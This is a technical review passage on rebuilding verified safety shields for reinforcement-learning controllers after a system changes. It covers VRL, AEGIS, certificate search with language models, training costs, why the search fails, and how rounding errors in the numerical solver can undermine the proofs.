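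The method requires a linear model. Xiong and Jagannathan suggest approximating a nonlinear system with a linear one and treating the error as noise. The proof covers this noise only up to a bound, which is 0.015 per step for the pendulum and 0.003 for the cart-pole. For a 1 m pendulum with a time step of 0.01 seconds, a linear model's error in the effect of gravity on angular velocity is about 0.002 radians per second per step at 30° and 0.056 at 90°. If the bound is in the same units, it covers the first error but not the second. The method would then suit a Segway with tight angle limits better than a pendulum that may swing almost to the horizontal.

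A finite schedule also limits how long the guarantee lasts. At 0.01 seconds per step, 500 steps cover five seconds, whereas VRL's certificates cover unlimited time. Xiong and Jagannathan's method can sometimes remove this limit. If every state possible at a later step was already possible at an earlier one, the method treats the earlier set of states as an invariant and stops. But their theorem for the shield itself covers only the steps in the schedule.

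They also compared their method with VRL's tool on 20 systems with fixed dynamics. Their method was much faster, and VRL's tool timed out on most of the systems. Like Shi and colleagues, they did not test rebuilding the shield for an existing network after changing the environment. But their backup controller depends only on the dynamics and the safety limits, so rebuilding it after a change should take about as long as building it the first time.

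### Certificates from language models

Large language models offer another way to search for certificates. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 systems with one to eight state variables. Of these, 68 require finding a controller as well as a certificate, as in re-synthesis. One language-model agent looks up a similar problem in a database of solved ones, and another proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller. The method tests the proposal on 5000 sample states, and then an automated solver checks the certificate's conditions for all states. If the check fails, the proposing agent receives the counterexamples and tries again.

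With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, this system solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 for a single prompt without the database or the feedback. With OpenAI's GPT-4o it solved 46, compared with 17. Both models are now well behind the best current models, which would probably do better. The solver checks every certificate, so a weaker model makes the search fail more often but doesn't make the proofs less reliable.

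The database is the part most relevant to re-synthesis because, after a small change, the most similar solved problem would be the same system before the change, and the agent would see its old certificate. Taheri and colleagues did not test this case. Their system solved 49 problems at the first attempt, only eight more than the single prompt did, so the examples may have helped little. They also instruct the model not to copy the example, which makes sense when the example comes from a different system but might be bad advice when the same pendulum has become 0.3 kg heavier.

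They report success rates and numbers of attempts but no running times, so their results do not show whether a language model would be faster than VRL, which takes a few minutes. Of the 90 solved problems, 63 needed only one main round, which can include up to four refinements. This suggests a modest number of model calls per problem, but the solver's checks can also be slow and sometimes time out.

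### What retraining costs now

Training has changed at least as much as synthesis since 2019, partly because simulators can now run on GPUs. In older set-ups, the CPU computes the physics, the GPU updates the network, and data has to move between them. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), keeping everything on the GPU cuts the time to train one policy on many robot tasks from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on a single GPU.

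*MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a set of GPU-simulated robot environments, reports training speeds of about 76,000 to 140,000 simulated steps per second for robot arms and hands. These runs used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Even at the lower speed, 1500 seconds of training would cover more than 100 million steps, and a pendulum is far simpler to simulate than a robot hand.

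However, using a GPU does not always make training faster. *ReForge* (2026) tested this on a different kind of task, choosing the quality of a video stream. With 64 parallel simulations, training with the GPU simulator was 2.5 times slower than with the ordinary one. It became faster between 256 and 1024 simulations, and with 4096 it was 4.5 times as fast. An engineer who moves an old training script to a GPU without changing its settings may gain nothing.

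Small control problems may not need a GPU. *SNAPO* (Goloubentsev and Karpichina, 2026) places the network inside a simulator whose equations are known and computes exactly how each weight affects the final result. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the simulator as a black box and has to estimate these effects from many noisy trials. On a single processor core, SNAPO trained a cart-pole controller in 5 seconds, about 11 times faster than PPO and 350 times faster than SAC (soft actor-critic), another common algorithm. This implies about 55 seconds for PPO and half an hour for SAC.

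These figures need some caution because Goloubentsev and Karpichina work for a software company, and their speed depends partly on a commercial library that compiles the calculation. On a gas storage problem, their method took 47 seconds and SAC about 14,000. When they wrote the same method in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, it took 636 seconds. So compiling the code made the method about 14 times faster, and the method itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 22. Their networks in the three main applications also have only 68 to 822 adjustable numbers, compared with more than a million in the 2019 change experiment.

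Still, Goloubentsev and Karpichina's approach suits re-synthesis well because, like VRL, it needs known equations for the system. An engineer who can write down the new dynamics for VRL to build a new shield can usually give the same equations to a simulator of this kind, which makes fast retraining possible too.

Plenty of training is still slow. In *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026), ordinary PPO took about 23 minutes per run on CartPole-v1, a standard version of the task, using a free cloud GPU, which is close to the 1500 seconds from 2019. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports about 5 hours for swinging up a pendulum and 15 hours for a cart-pole on one workstation GPU. Its algorithm has to learn the dynamics from a few dozen recorded runs and spends a lot of computation on each. This is closer to the case of a real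 machine that has changed in an unknown way, but there VRL would have no model either.

The cart-pole appears in most of these studies, so it allows a rough comparison:

| Cart-pole task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training, very small network, known equations | 5 s | Goloubentsev and Karpichina |
| Training, smaller network, 2019 | 990 s | Zhu and colleagues |
| Training, ordinary PPO | about 23 min | *Not All Transitions Matter* |
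| Training, dynamics learned from few runs | about 15 h | *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* |
| Shield, linear model, 500 steps | 1.24 s | Xiong and Jagannathan |
| Shield, AEGIS | 118 to 222 s | Shi and colleagues |
| Shield, VRL, after the pole became longer | 239 s | Zhu and colleagues |
| Shield, VRL, first synthesis | 998 s | Zhu and colleagues |

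The tasks, networks and machines differ, so the ratio between two rows depends heavily on which rows are compared. The fastest shield synthesis is more than 40,000 times faster than the slowest training, while the fastest training is 200 times faster than the slowest shield synthesis. The fairest comparison is probably between methods that are given the equations and run on ordinary processors, where training takes 5 seconds and synthesizing a shield takes between one second and a few minutes. The 2.6- to 6.3-fold advantage that Zhu and colleagues found in 2019 is therefore weak evidence about a small system today, where either may be faster.

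Synthesis may keep a clearer speed advantage on large systems. Xiong and Jagannathan verified a backup controller for a helicopter model with 448 state variables in under eight minutes on average, and one for a model with 896 in about 49 minutes. They left both models out of their training experiments because reinforcement learning struggles to find a reasonable controller for such models within an hour. But the models consist of 16 and 32 slightly altered copies of one 28-variable helicopter, and the copies do not affect each other, so an engineer could verify them one at a time or train a separate small network for each. A single machine with 448 interacting variables would be a harder test for both methods.

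## When does the search fail to find a new shield?

VRL found a new shield in all four change experiments of 2019, but it has ended without one in other tests. The search can fail because no controller can keep the changed system safe, as with the weak motor that cannot overcome the drift. More computing time won't help then, and the engineer has to change the machine or relax the rules. The search can also fail because it missed a safe controller, in which case the engineer should change the search instead.

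VRL's output does not show which case applies, because its verification step can prove that a program is safe but not that it is unsafe. When the solver returns no certificate, the program may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a polynomial of higher degree. A suitable polynomial may also exist, but the solver cannot express one of the conditions as sums of squares. (Some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but still aren't sums of squares.) In all three cases, VRL halves the box around the chosen initial state and searches again.

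As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, this loop may never end. Suppose the motor is too weak to keep the system safe when it starts at 0.8, and VRL has placed its box around that state. After 20 halvings the box is about a millionth of its original width, but it still contains 0.8, so no safe program exists for it. The loop would behave the same way if a safe program existed but needed a higher degree. In practice, someone stops the run after an hour or two and records a timeout.

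AEGIS also isn't guaranteed to find a shield. It adjusts its linear program until the program can handle every initial state, and Shi and colleagues guarantee a result only if this process converges. AEGIS also stops without a shield if its step-by-step removal of dangerous states does not converge, although this failure did not occur in their experiments.

### The degree of the certificate

The search can fail when the degree of the certificate is too low or too high for the system. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree and gave VRL two hours for each attempt. It found no shield for the pendulum or the self-driving car at degree two, or for the platoon of eight cars at degree eight.

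Low-degree certificates fail when the shapes they can describe are too simple. Shi and colleagues tried VRL with certificates of degree one, and the search did not converge. For the pendulum with a 30° limit, it could not converge with any program. The upright position is halfway between a 30° lean to the left and one to the right, so a linear function's value there is the average of its values at the two leans. Both leans are unsafe, so E must be positive at each of them and is therefore positive at the upright position too. But the pendulum may start upright, so E must be zero or negative there. Smaller boxes don't help, because every safe state lies between two unsafe ones.

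At degree two, the invariant can be an ellipse. The pendulum's initial states form a square, with η and ω both between −20 and 20. An ellipse that contains all four corners has to extend to at least 28.3 (20 times √2) in one of the two directions. If the limit on both variables is 30, such an ellipse barely fits. If it is 25, no single ellipse works. A curve of degree four can follow the square much more closely. The region

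η⁴ + ω⁴ − η²ω² ≤ 20⁴

contains the whole square and never extends beyond 21.5 in either direction.

This calculation covers only the first two conditions on a certificate. The backup program must also keep the system inside the region, which rules out many more shapes. But VRL can cover the square with several ellipses, each with its own linear law. It could do so in the degree-two runs and still found nothing in two hours.

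If a change tightens the limits, the old degree may no longer be enough. An engineer who reruns VRL with the old sketch could get a timeout even though a safe program exists and a higher degree would make it possible to prove that program safe.

High degrees fail because the polynomials become too large. In Xiong and Jagannathan's version, the platoon has 15 state variables, and the number of coefficients grows much faster than for the pendulum:

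| Degree | Pendulum (2 variables) | Platoon (15 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 136 |
| 4 | 15 | 3,876 |
| 8 | 45 | 490,314 |

Raising the degree is a cheap thing to try on a pendulum. On the platoon it soon becomes impractical.

### More state variables

Xiong and Jagannathan ran VRL's tool on 20 linear systems with 2 to 224 state variables. It found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them. Their own method, which searches for a schedule of linear laws, verified a controller for each of the 20, so safe controllers almost certainly existed for the 13 systems and VRL's search missed them. Some doubt remains because the schedules cover only 500 or 1000 steps, while VRL looks for a proof over unlimited time.

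The number of variables alone does not determine whether the search finds a shield. VRL's tool solved seven of the 20 systems, but only six have 15 variables or fewer, so it must have solved at least one larger system. One attempt with Xiong and Jagannathan's own method took about twice as long on a helicopter model with 112 variables as on a platoon with 120.

Still, extra variables hurt VRL in several ways. They worsen the geometric problem with ellipses. With n variables that all start within the same distance of zero, a single degree-two certificate must extend at least √n times that distance in some direction. For 16 variables that start between −20 and 20, that is at least 80. If the limit on every variable is lower than that, the engineer needs either more branches or a higher degree, which brings thousands of coefficients. The number of branches also grows quickly. Covering the initial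 region with boxes of half its width takes four boxes for the pendulum's square, but 65,536 for a region with 16 variables. VRL may need far fewer branches, but this isn't guaranteed.

Faster methods run into the same problem on larger models. Xiong and Jagannathan's own search timed out after an hour on a model with 1792 variables, made of 64 slightly altered helicopters. A safe controller almost certainly exists for this model, because the helicopters don't affect each other and the method verifies a single helicopter in about two seconds.

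The search can also fail by chance. On an oscillator model with 144 variables, an attempt with one random family of linear laws took about 6 seconds on average, and getting a verified controller took 39, so the search needed about seven families on average. A single failed attempt therefore does not show that the system is too hard.

A search that fails to prove complete safety can still produce a weaker shield. When Xiong and Jagannathan raised the noise on the pendulum from 0.015 to 0.0175 per step, their method could no longer prove it completely safe, but it could show that the probability of being in a safe state was at least 97%, averaged over the steps. With this weaker shield, the pendulum broke the safety rule 13 times during training, compared with 1890 times without a shield. VRL can't provide a partial guarantee like this, because its solver either finds a certificate or doesn't.

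### A network with the wrong aims

The search can also go wrong before the solver starts, because VRL looks for a program that resembles the neural policy. Xiong and Jagannathan tested how much this matters on a pendulum that had to stay within 90° of the vertical. They trained one network with a reward for safety alone and another with an added reward for keeping the pendulum moving at an angular velocity above 0.1 in either direction. They derived 50 linear programs from each network by imitation and checked them with VRL's verifier, which verified 35 from the first network and none from the second.

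A likely reason is that a single linear law cannot both keep the pendulum safe and copy the second network. Near the upright position, such a law either brings the pendulum to rest or lets its swings grow, apart from the borderline case where they stay the same size. Coming to rest is safe, but the second network learned to do the opposite. The more closely a program copies that network's pushes, the closer it gets to letting the swings grow.

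The verifier found no safety proof for any of the 50 programs, but some of them may have been safe. The test also gives little evidence of how often VRL as a whole would fail, because VRL can return to the random search or add branches. But even the network trained only for safety produced 15 programs that the verifier could not prove safe, so imitation is unreliable on an easy problem too.

This weakness matters most when the safety specification changes. If the pendulum becomes heavier, the old network still pushes it toward upright, but too weakly. A new rule can instead make the network's objective wrong. Suppose a network has learned to keep a car in the middle of the road, and someone puts an obstacle there. The network steers straight at the obstacle, and the search scores programs higher if they do the same. If the simulated runs are too short to reach the obstacle, the score doesn't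 penalize this. The search can still succeed despite such a conflict, as when VRL found a shield for the car with a new obstacle.

The program can also be built without imitating the network. Xiong and Jagannathan do this with LQR, as do Shi and colleagues. But when Zhu and colleagues considered alternatives to imitation in 2019, they failed to train a linear program directly, without a network to guide it, and found that LQR controllers often broke the safety limits.

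LQR does not take the unsafe states as input, so if only the safety specification changes, it returns the same program as before. Shi and colleagues measured the effect by switching off the part of AEGIS that corrects the LQR program. Across their eight systems, an average of 43 runs in 1000 became unsafe with the resulting shields, compared with none for the full method.

The method therefore has to account for unsafe states in some other way. Xiong and Jagannathan do this in the verification step, while AEGIS relies on the environment's reward to penalise unsafe states. After a rule change, the engineer would have to update that reward too, or AEGIS would be improving the program under the old rule.

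Direct training can also work better than Zhu and colleagues' experience suggests. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained an oscillator's controller as a program from the start. The program consists of two linear laws and a condition for switching between them. One law pushes the system away from an obstacle, and the other then takes it to its target.

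Zhu and colleagues also expected imitation to reduce the number of interventions. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this benefit is small or that other design choices can outweigh it. AEGIS's shields, built without imitation, intervened an average of 313 times per 1000 runs, compared with 473 for VRL's. The two tools also use different override rules, so these figures do not isolate the effect of imitation. Still, they give an engineer little reason to require imitation when the old network's objective conflicts with the new rule.

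### Does the safe region have to be convex?

An obstacle might also make the search fail. Shi and colleagues say that VRL, like AEGIS, needs a convex safe region because it uses convex optimisation to find its certificates. If they were right, VRL could not build a shield for any system with an obstacle in the middle of its safe region.

They confuse the set of unsafe states with the set of certificates. VRL needs the set of certificates to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two valid certificates for the same program is also valid. This holds whatever shape the set of unsafe states has, because a weighted average of two positive numbers is positive, and a weighted average of two numbers that are zero or negative is zero or negative.

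A small example shows that a certificate can deal with a hole in the safe region. A point moves in a plane, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The point starts near (2, 0), with each coordinate at most 0.1 away. The backup program turns the point's position around the origin by a fixed angle at each step, which a linear law can do. The following polynomial of degree four is a valid certificate:

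E(x, y) = (x² + y² − 4)² − 1

- **Unsafe states.** Let q = 1 − x² − y², which is zero or positive everywhere in the obstacle. Then E = 8 + 6q + q², so E is at least 8 there.
- **Initial states.** Here x² + y² lies between 3.61 and 4.42, so E is at most about −0.82.
- **Transitions.** The point's distance from the origin never changes, so E never changes either.

The invariant is a ring around the obstacle, with an inner radius of about 1.73 and an outer radius of about 2.24. Neither the safe region nor the invariant is convex. VRL can also build a non-convex invariant from several branches, because the union of two overlapping ellipses is usually not convex.

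The self-driving car experiment, in which VRL found a shield after the change, is weaker evidence than the algebra because Zhu and colleagues do not state how they encoded the obstacle. In Shi and colleagues' version of the car, the state consists only of the heading and the distance from the centre of the road. This model cannot place an obstacle at a particular point along the road. It can only forbid a range of distances from the centre, and forbidding everything more than a metre to the right, for instance, leaves a convex safe region. If Zhu and colleagues used a similar model, AEGIS might also have found a shield after the change. If their model also included the car's position along the road, the obstacle could have made a hole in the safe region.

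A hole can make the search harder, even though it does not make a certificate impossible. A car may have to pass an obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others, and a single linear law may not be able to produce both paths. VRL then needs more branches, and the old network is a poor guide to where to place them because it never had to avoid the obstacle.

### Checking whether a safe controller exists

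Sometimes a short calculation can show that no shield exists before the search starts. For example, a pendulum 1 m long might weigh 1 kg and be allowed to start at rest, leaning at 20°. Gravity pulls it outwards with a torque of about 3.4 newton-metres, so a motor that can produce 4 newton-metres can bring it back. If the pendulum becomes 0.3 kg heavier, the torque rises to about 4.4 newton-metres. The motor can no longer hold it at 20°, and the torque grows as the pendulum leans further, so it will fall whatever the controller does. VRL could run for days without finding a shield.

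More complicated requirements need an automated check. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) run one before they deploy a shield. They write the safety requirement as a logical formula and test whether the shield has a permitted action for every situation the environment may produce. If it does, the requirement is called realizable. This is stricter than being satisfiable, which means only that at least one possible run meets the requirement. The requirement for the heavier pendulum is satisfiable because the pendulum might start perfectly upright and stay there, but it isn't realizable because the pendulum might also start at 20°.

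Kim and colleagues write their formulas in an extension of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold at the next step or at all future steps. The extension adds real numbers, so formulas can refer to positions and speeds. If formulas can also refer freely to earlier values, the check may never finish, which would leave the engineer no better off than with VRL. Kim and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the formula so that it computes the relevant part of the next state from the current state and action. They prove that the check always finishes for formulas that can be rewritten this way. In their setting, the rewriting requires deterministic dynamics for the variables that matter to safety. For rules that span several steps, it also requires a finite number of regions and a finite time horizon.

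The check was tested on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles with a laser scanner. The shield forbids collisions. It also forbids repeating a recent action in the same place, because a robot that only avoids collisions tends to move back and forth without getting anywhere. The two rules can conflict in a tight spot, where only a few actions avoid a collision and the robot may have recently used all of them.

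How often this happens depends on how many past steps the shield remembers and how finely it distinguishes between actions. Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes with each of nine settings and counted those in which the shield had no permitted action left:

| Steps remembered | Coarse grid of actions (3) | Medium grid (5) | Fine grid (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

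With the fine grid and 100 remembered steps, the shield never ran out of actions in the 500 episodes, so testing alone would have passed this setting. But the check showed that the setting is unrealizable, so in some situation every action breaks a rule. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, 500 episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%.

Applying the check to VRL's systems would require a formula that includes the dynamics and the initial states. The robot turns and moves by a chosen amount at each step and carries no momentum into the next, so looking one step ahead is enough to avoid a collision. A pendulum has momentum, so it can be within its limits but already certain to break them. A check that covered every state within the limits would reject the pendulum, even though a well-controlled one never gets into such a state.

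Dividing the states into large regions might also make the check reject a pendulum that a good controller could keep safe. If the formula records only which region the pendulum enters next, the check has to allow for every state in that region, including some that the pendulum could not reach. Smaller regions reduce this error, but their number grows quickly. At 100 intervals per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 regions and the cart-pole, with four variables, needs 100 million.

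Knowing that a safe controller exists would not guarantee that VRL finds one, because the controller might not be a short linear program with a polynomial certificate of the chosen degree. But it would give the engineer a reason to try a higher degree, another sketch or a search without imitation before buying a stronger motor.

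## Does the new proof hold on the real system?

Re-synthesis depends on an accurate description of what has changed. This was easy to provide in the 2019 experiments, because Zhu and colleagues made each change themselves. They described it to VRL and tested the new shield in a simulation of the changed system. On a real machine, the engineer may know that the pendulum is behaving oddly but not why.

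The new certificate is a proof about the equations the engineer typed in. A simulation that uses the same equations can reveal bugs in the shield's code but not errors in the equations.

### One wrong number causes two errors

The scalar system s′ = s + 0.1(ks + a) shows the effect of a wrong parameter. As before, the backup program is a = −3s, the invariant runs from −1 to 1, and the system is unsafe once s reaches 1.5. Suppose k rises from 1 to 4, but the engineer mismeasures it and enters 2.

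The first error is in the proof. With k = 2, the backup program gives s′ = 0.9s, so the old certificate passes the re-check. On the real system, the same program gives s′ = 1.1s, so the state grows even when the backup program is in control.

The second error is in the override rule, which uses the same k. At s = 0.9, the network chooses a = −1. The shield predicts a next state of 0.98 and allows the action, but the system moves to 1.16. If the backup program takes over, the state goes to 1.28, 1.40 and then 1.54, which is unsafe.

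A smaller mistake may do no harm. If the real k is 2.5, the backup program still works, because it moves the state from s to 0.95s. The override rule still predicts states that are too low by 0.05s, so the state can leave the invariant, but it can't get past about 1.053 whatever the network does. That is well below the safety limit of 1.5. If the limit were 1.02, the old certificate would still pass the re-check, but the real system could become unsafe.

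Overestimating k isn't entirely safe either. If the real k is 1 and the engineer enters 2, the backup program works better than expected. But at s = 1, the shield allows an extreme action of −22 because the predicted next state is −1. The real next state is −1.1, which is unsafe.

An engineer who is unsure of k can do the proof for a range of values. If k lies between 1 and 2.5, the backup program gives between 0.8s and 0.95s, and the old certificate is valid across that range. As with a disturbance, the override rule then has to check the next states for both ends of the range, which makes the shield intervene more often.

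### Errors in the equations

Even with the right mass and length, VRL's model is an approximation. Zhu and colleagues note that Euler's method, which moves in straight-line steps, can be inaccurate when the dynamics are highly nonlinear.

Euler's method makes only a small error for the pendulum. Take a pendulum 1 m long that weighs 1 kg, leans at 20° and moves outwards at 20° per second under the backup program for the 90° limit. Over one step of 0.01 seconds, Euler's method gets the angle wrong by less than a hundredth of a degree. The error is easier to see in the scalar system, where steps are ten times as long. With k = 2, s = 0.9 and a = −0.8, Euler's method predicts exactly 1, the edge of the invariant, but the exact solution is about 1.011, which is outside it.

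These errors don't simply add up over thousands of steps, because the shield measures the state again at every step. Whenever it allows the network's action, the real next state is at most one step's error away from the invariant. Errors can build up only while the backup program is in control, and only if that program barely holds the system in place.

Zhu and colleagues point to higher-order methods such as Runge-Kutta, which evaluate the rate of change at several points within a step. These methods would suit the override rule, which only has to compute one next state at a time, but they would make the search for a certificate much harder. With cubic dynamics and a degree-four certificate, condition 3 is a polynomial of degree 12 under Euler's method. The standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method applies the dynamics four times in a row, which raises the degree to 324. It's more practical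 to keep Euler's method in the proof, bound its error, and add the bound to the disturbance d.

The proof also covers only the moments when the controller acts. If it acts every hundredth of a second, a car at 20 m/s moves 20 cm between actions, so a thin barrier could fit between two consecutive states that are both safe. The engineer can prevent this by making the obstacle in the model at least that much thicker than the real one.

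The polynomial approximation is a second source of error. Gravity pulls the pendulum over in proportion to sin η, which isn't a polynomial. Zhu and colleagues replace such functions with Taylor expansions but don't say how many terms they keep. Keeping the first two terms gives η − η³/6, which the table compares with the linear approximation, η.

| Lean | sin η | η − η³/6 | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.5000 | 0.4997 | 0.5236 |
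| 60° | 0.8660 | 0.8558 | 1.0472 |
| 90° | 1.0000 | 0.9248 | 1.5708 |

For the Segway with its 30° limit, the cubic approximation is nearly exact. At 90° it makes gravity 7.5% too weak, so the model pendulum is easier to keep safe than the real one. The error is at most η⁵/120, or about 0.08 at 90°, and a proof that allows for any error up to that bound also holds for the true sine. Zhu and colleagues' framework permits such a proof, since they say d can account for unmodelled dynamics as well as noise.

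The bound on d is harder to justify. Zhu and colleagues assume that an engineer can estimate tight upper and lower limits at runtime by fitting a normal distribution to data. But a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is three standard deviations, about one disturbance in 370 exceeds it, which at 100 steps per second is roughly one every four seconds. At five standard deviations, it is about one every five hours. Both figures hold only if the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, which wind gusts, for example, are not.

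A single disturbance larger than the bound rarely causes an accident, because it matters only when the system is near the edge of the invariant. Still, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. A physical limit is a better bound where one exists, such as the sharpest bend on the roads a car will use. But a larger bound leaves fewer certificates to find, or none.

A physical machine adds sensor errors and delays. If the angle sensor is off by a degree, the shield may be checking the wrong state, and if the motor responds a step late, the action that the shield checked isn't the one that moves the pendulum. Zhu et al. and Shi et al. ran all their tests in simulation, so their results do not show how large these effects are.

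### When the solver's answer is not a proof

The certificate can also be wrong for the model itself. VRL gets its certificates from Mosek, a commercial solver that, like most such solvers, calculates with rounded numbers. In the scalar example, the proof of condition 3 depends on the identity 0.36s² = (0.6s)². A numerical solver might return (0.60000001s)² instead. The two sides would then differ by about 0.000000012s², so the algebra would no longer prove condition 3.

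*A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) attributes the mismatch to how most solvers work. They start with a sum of squares that does not equal the required polynomial and adjust it until the two are close enough, typically leaving a difference of around 10⁻⁸ in the coefficients. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) treats the result as if the solver had slightly changed the polynomial's coefficients and solved that problem instead.

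An error of 10⁻⁸ is tiny next to a 7.5% error in gravity, and it is often harmless. One of the three certificates that Zhu and colleagues print for the pendulum with the 23° limit has coefficients of up to 115,496. Condition 2 requires this certificate to be zero or negative at the corner of the initial region where the angle and the angular velocity are both 20°. Its value there, computed in radians, is about −5.6. The printed coefficients are whole numbers, but rounding them can change this value by less than 1, so the condition holds at that corner with room to spare.

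But a solver can also return an answer that is completely wrong. Roux (2022), in a talk with the same title, gives the example of a short program that starts with two numbers x and y, where x² + y² is at most 2.25. It then repeatedly replaces x with xy and y with minus the new x. A solver returned a polynomial that was supposed to stay positive forever:

1 + 2.46x² + 2.46y² − 2.46x²y² − 0.0000005(x⁴ + y⁴)

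The new proof doesn't hold on the real system. Starting from x = y = 1.06, the program reaches (−1.59, 1.59) after three rounds, where the polynomial is about −2.4. Roux writes that numerical optimisation can give incorrect results "without warning", and shows that it did so in a 2015 paper by Adjé, Garoche and Magron, where a degree-six invariant is wrong, although other invariants of this kind are correct.

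### Checking a certificate

There is a cheap way to check. A solver represents a sum of squares as a matrix, and the sum is valid if the matrix is positive semidefinite, the matrix equivalent of a number that is zero or positive. Martin-Dorel and Roux proceed in three steps:

1. They check that the matrix can produce every term of the polynomial.
2. They measure the largest mismatch δ between the polynomial's coefficients and those that the matrix produces.
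3. They subtract δ times the number of rows from each diagonal entry and test whether the matrix is still positive semidefinite.

If the check passes, an exact sum of squares exists close to the solver's answer, and that is enough for a proof even if nobody finds it. For a condition of degree 12 in two variables, the matrix has 28 rows, so with a mismatch of 10⁻⁸ the amount to subtract is only 0.00000028.

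The test in step 3 is a Cholesky decomposition, which is roughly a square root for matrices and fails if the matrix has a negative direction. It uses rounded numbers too, but its rounding error has a known limit, which the method also subtracts. Martin-Dorel and Roux checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. In practice, the check takes very little time compared with the solver, so adding it to VRL would hardly slow re-synthesis. Zhu and colleagues don't mention checking Mosek's output this way.

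The method needs a margin, and condition 3 doesn't always have one. If the system starts at rest at s = 0, it stays there, so E(s) − E(s′) is zero. Subtracting anything from a matrix that includes a constant term then makes the test fail. In the scalar example, the engineer can avoid this by leaving out the constant and using only the term s. The matrix is then the single number 0.36, which leaves plenty of margin.

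Another option is to turn the solver's decimals into fractions and check the conditions exactly. For the same kind of safety proof, *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) recovers polynomials with fractional coefficients that satisfy every condition exactly. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) rounds the solver's numbers, often to five decimal places, and then uses the algebra program Mathematica to check the resulting invariant.

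Exact checks also have limits. Martin-Dorel and Roux warn that the fractions can become enormous during the calculation. Some problems have no solution in fractions, just as x² = 2 has none, so rounding can't help. *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) proposes a method for certifying that such problems have a solution.

The backup program may still be safe if the check fails, so the engineer can ask the solver for a certificate with a larger margin and check again. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, found that existing tools for guaranteed solving were often inadequate for finding invariants, and reported early success with their own padding method. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) notes that a solver's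 tolerances alone give no guarantee, so a check is still needed.

### What AEGIS verifies

AEGIS avoids polynomial certificates, but its proof covers less of the shield. The proof shows that the linear backup program is safe when it controls a linear model of the system from the start. It doesn't cover the threshold for overriding the network, which AEGIS tunes in simulation.

Shi and colleagues tested how much the choice of thresholds matters by using random ones with the same kind of verified backup program. Averaged over their eight systems, 117 runs in 1000 became unsafe, compared with zero for the tuned thresholds. With no shield, 79 became unsafe, so a shield built around a verified program can be worse than none.

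They blame thresholds that are either too strict or too lenient. An overly strict threshold seems unlikely to cause unsafe runs, because a threshold of zero would keep the verified backup program in control all the time. The more likely problem is that the rule compares two actions without checking whether the backup program could still save the system from its current state. Switching repeatedly between two controllers can also destabilise a system that either could control alone.

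The tuned thresholds had no failures in 1000 runs per system, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% per run. But this figure applies only to the network and environment in the simulation.

In the scalar system with k = 1, suppose the threshold is 2.9. The worst possible network always pushes outwards by just under 2.9 more than the backup program would, so the shield never intervenes. The state then follows s′ = 0.8s + 0.29 and levels off at 1.45, just below the limit of 1.5. If k rises to 2, the backup program is still safe on its own, but with this network the state follows s′ = 0.9s + 0.29 and, starting from 0.8, passes the limit in four steps.

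This example also suggests a way to prove a threshold safe. The shield never lets the network differ from the backup program by more than the threshold, so an engineer can treat the difference as a disturbance with that bound. For k = 2, any threshold below 1.5 is safe with any network. But a threshold that works for every network may be stricter than one tuned for a particular network, and so cause more interventions.

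### How well does the inferred model fit?

AEGIS's linear model is itself an estimate, which makes it relevant to an engineer who doesn't know what has changed. Shi and colleagues compared the model with the original simulator over 5000 steps for each system. The average error was 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, and it fell to 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when they built the model around a point where the system is at rest. (Their text calls this a mean squared error and their table a mean absolute error.)

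These errors are suspiciously small. At a lean of 20°, a linear model overestimates the pull of gravity on a pendulum by about 2%. Perhaps the systems spent nearly all of the 5000 steps close to rest, where any reasonable linear model fits, or perhaps the simulators are almost linear themselves. Either way, the test doesn't show how well the method would work for a pendulum that swings widely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS needs systems that a linear model approximates well, and that applying it to a broader class of nonlinear systems needs more work.

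The printed pendulum example has a more basic problem. In the model, the angular velocity ω changes at a rate of η, the angle, and η changes at a rate of 1.9027η − ω + c, where c is the action. The final backup program sets c = −1.9126η + 0.9889ω, which cancels nearly all of η's rate of change. A pendulum that starts at 20° and 20° per second would therefore stay at almost the same angle while its angular velocity rose by about 20° per second every second, passing the limit of 30° per second after half a second.

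The numbers make more sense if the two expressions give the next state rather than the state's rate of change. The final program is then safe, but so is the first one when it starts from the corner that Shi and colleagues give as its counterexample. The mistake may be only in how they wrote up the example, but it still shows how much a proof depends on reading the equations the same way everywhere.

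Inferring the dynamics of a real machine is harder still. To build its model, AEGIS changes each variable by only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This works in a simulator, but no ordinary sensor on a pendulum could detect such a small change. An engineer would have to use larger movements and average out the noise. Zhu and colleagues say that known algorithms can infer unknown dynamics from online experiments, but they didn't include this step in their tests.

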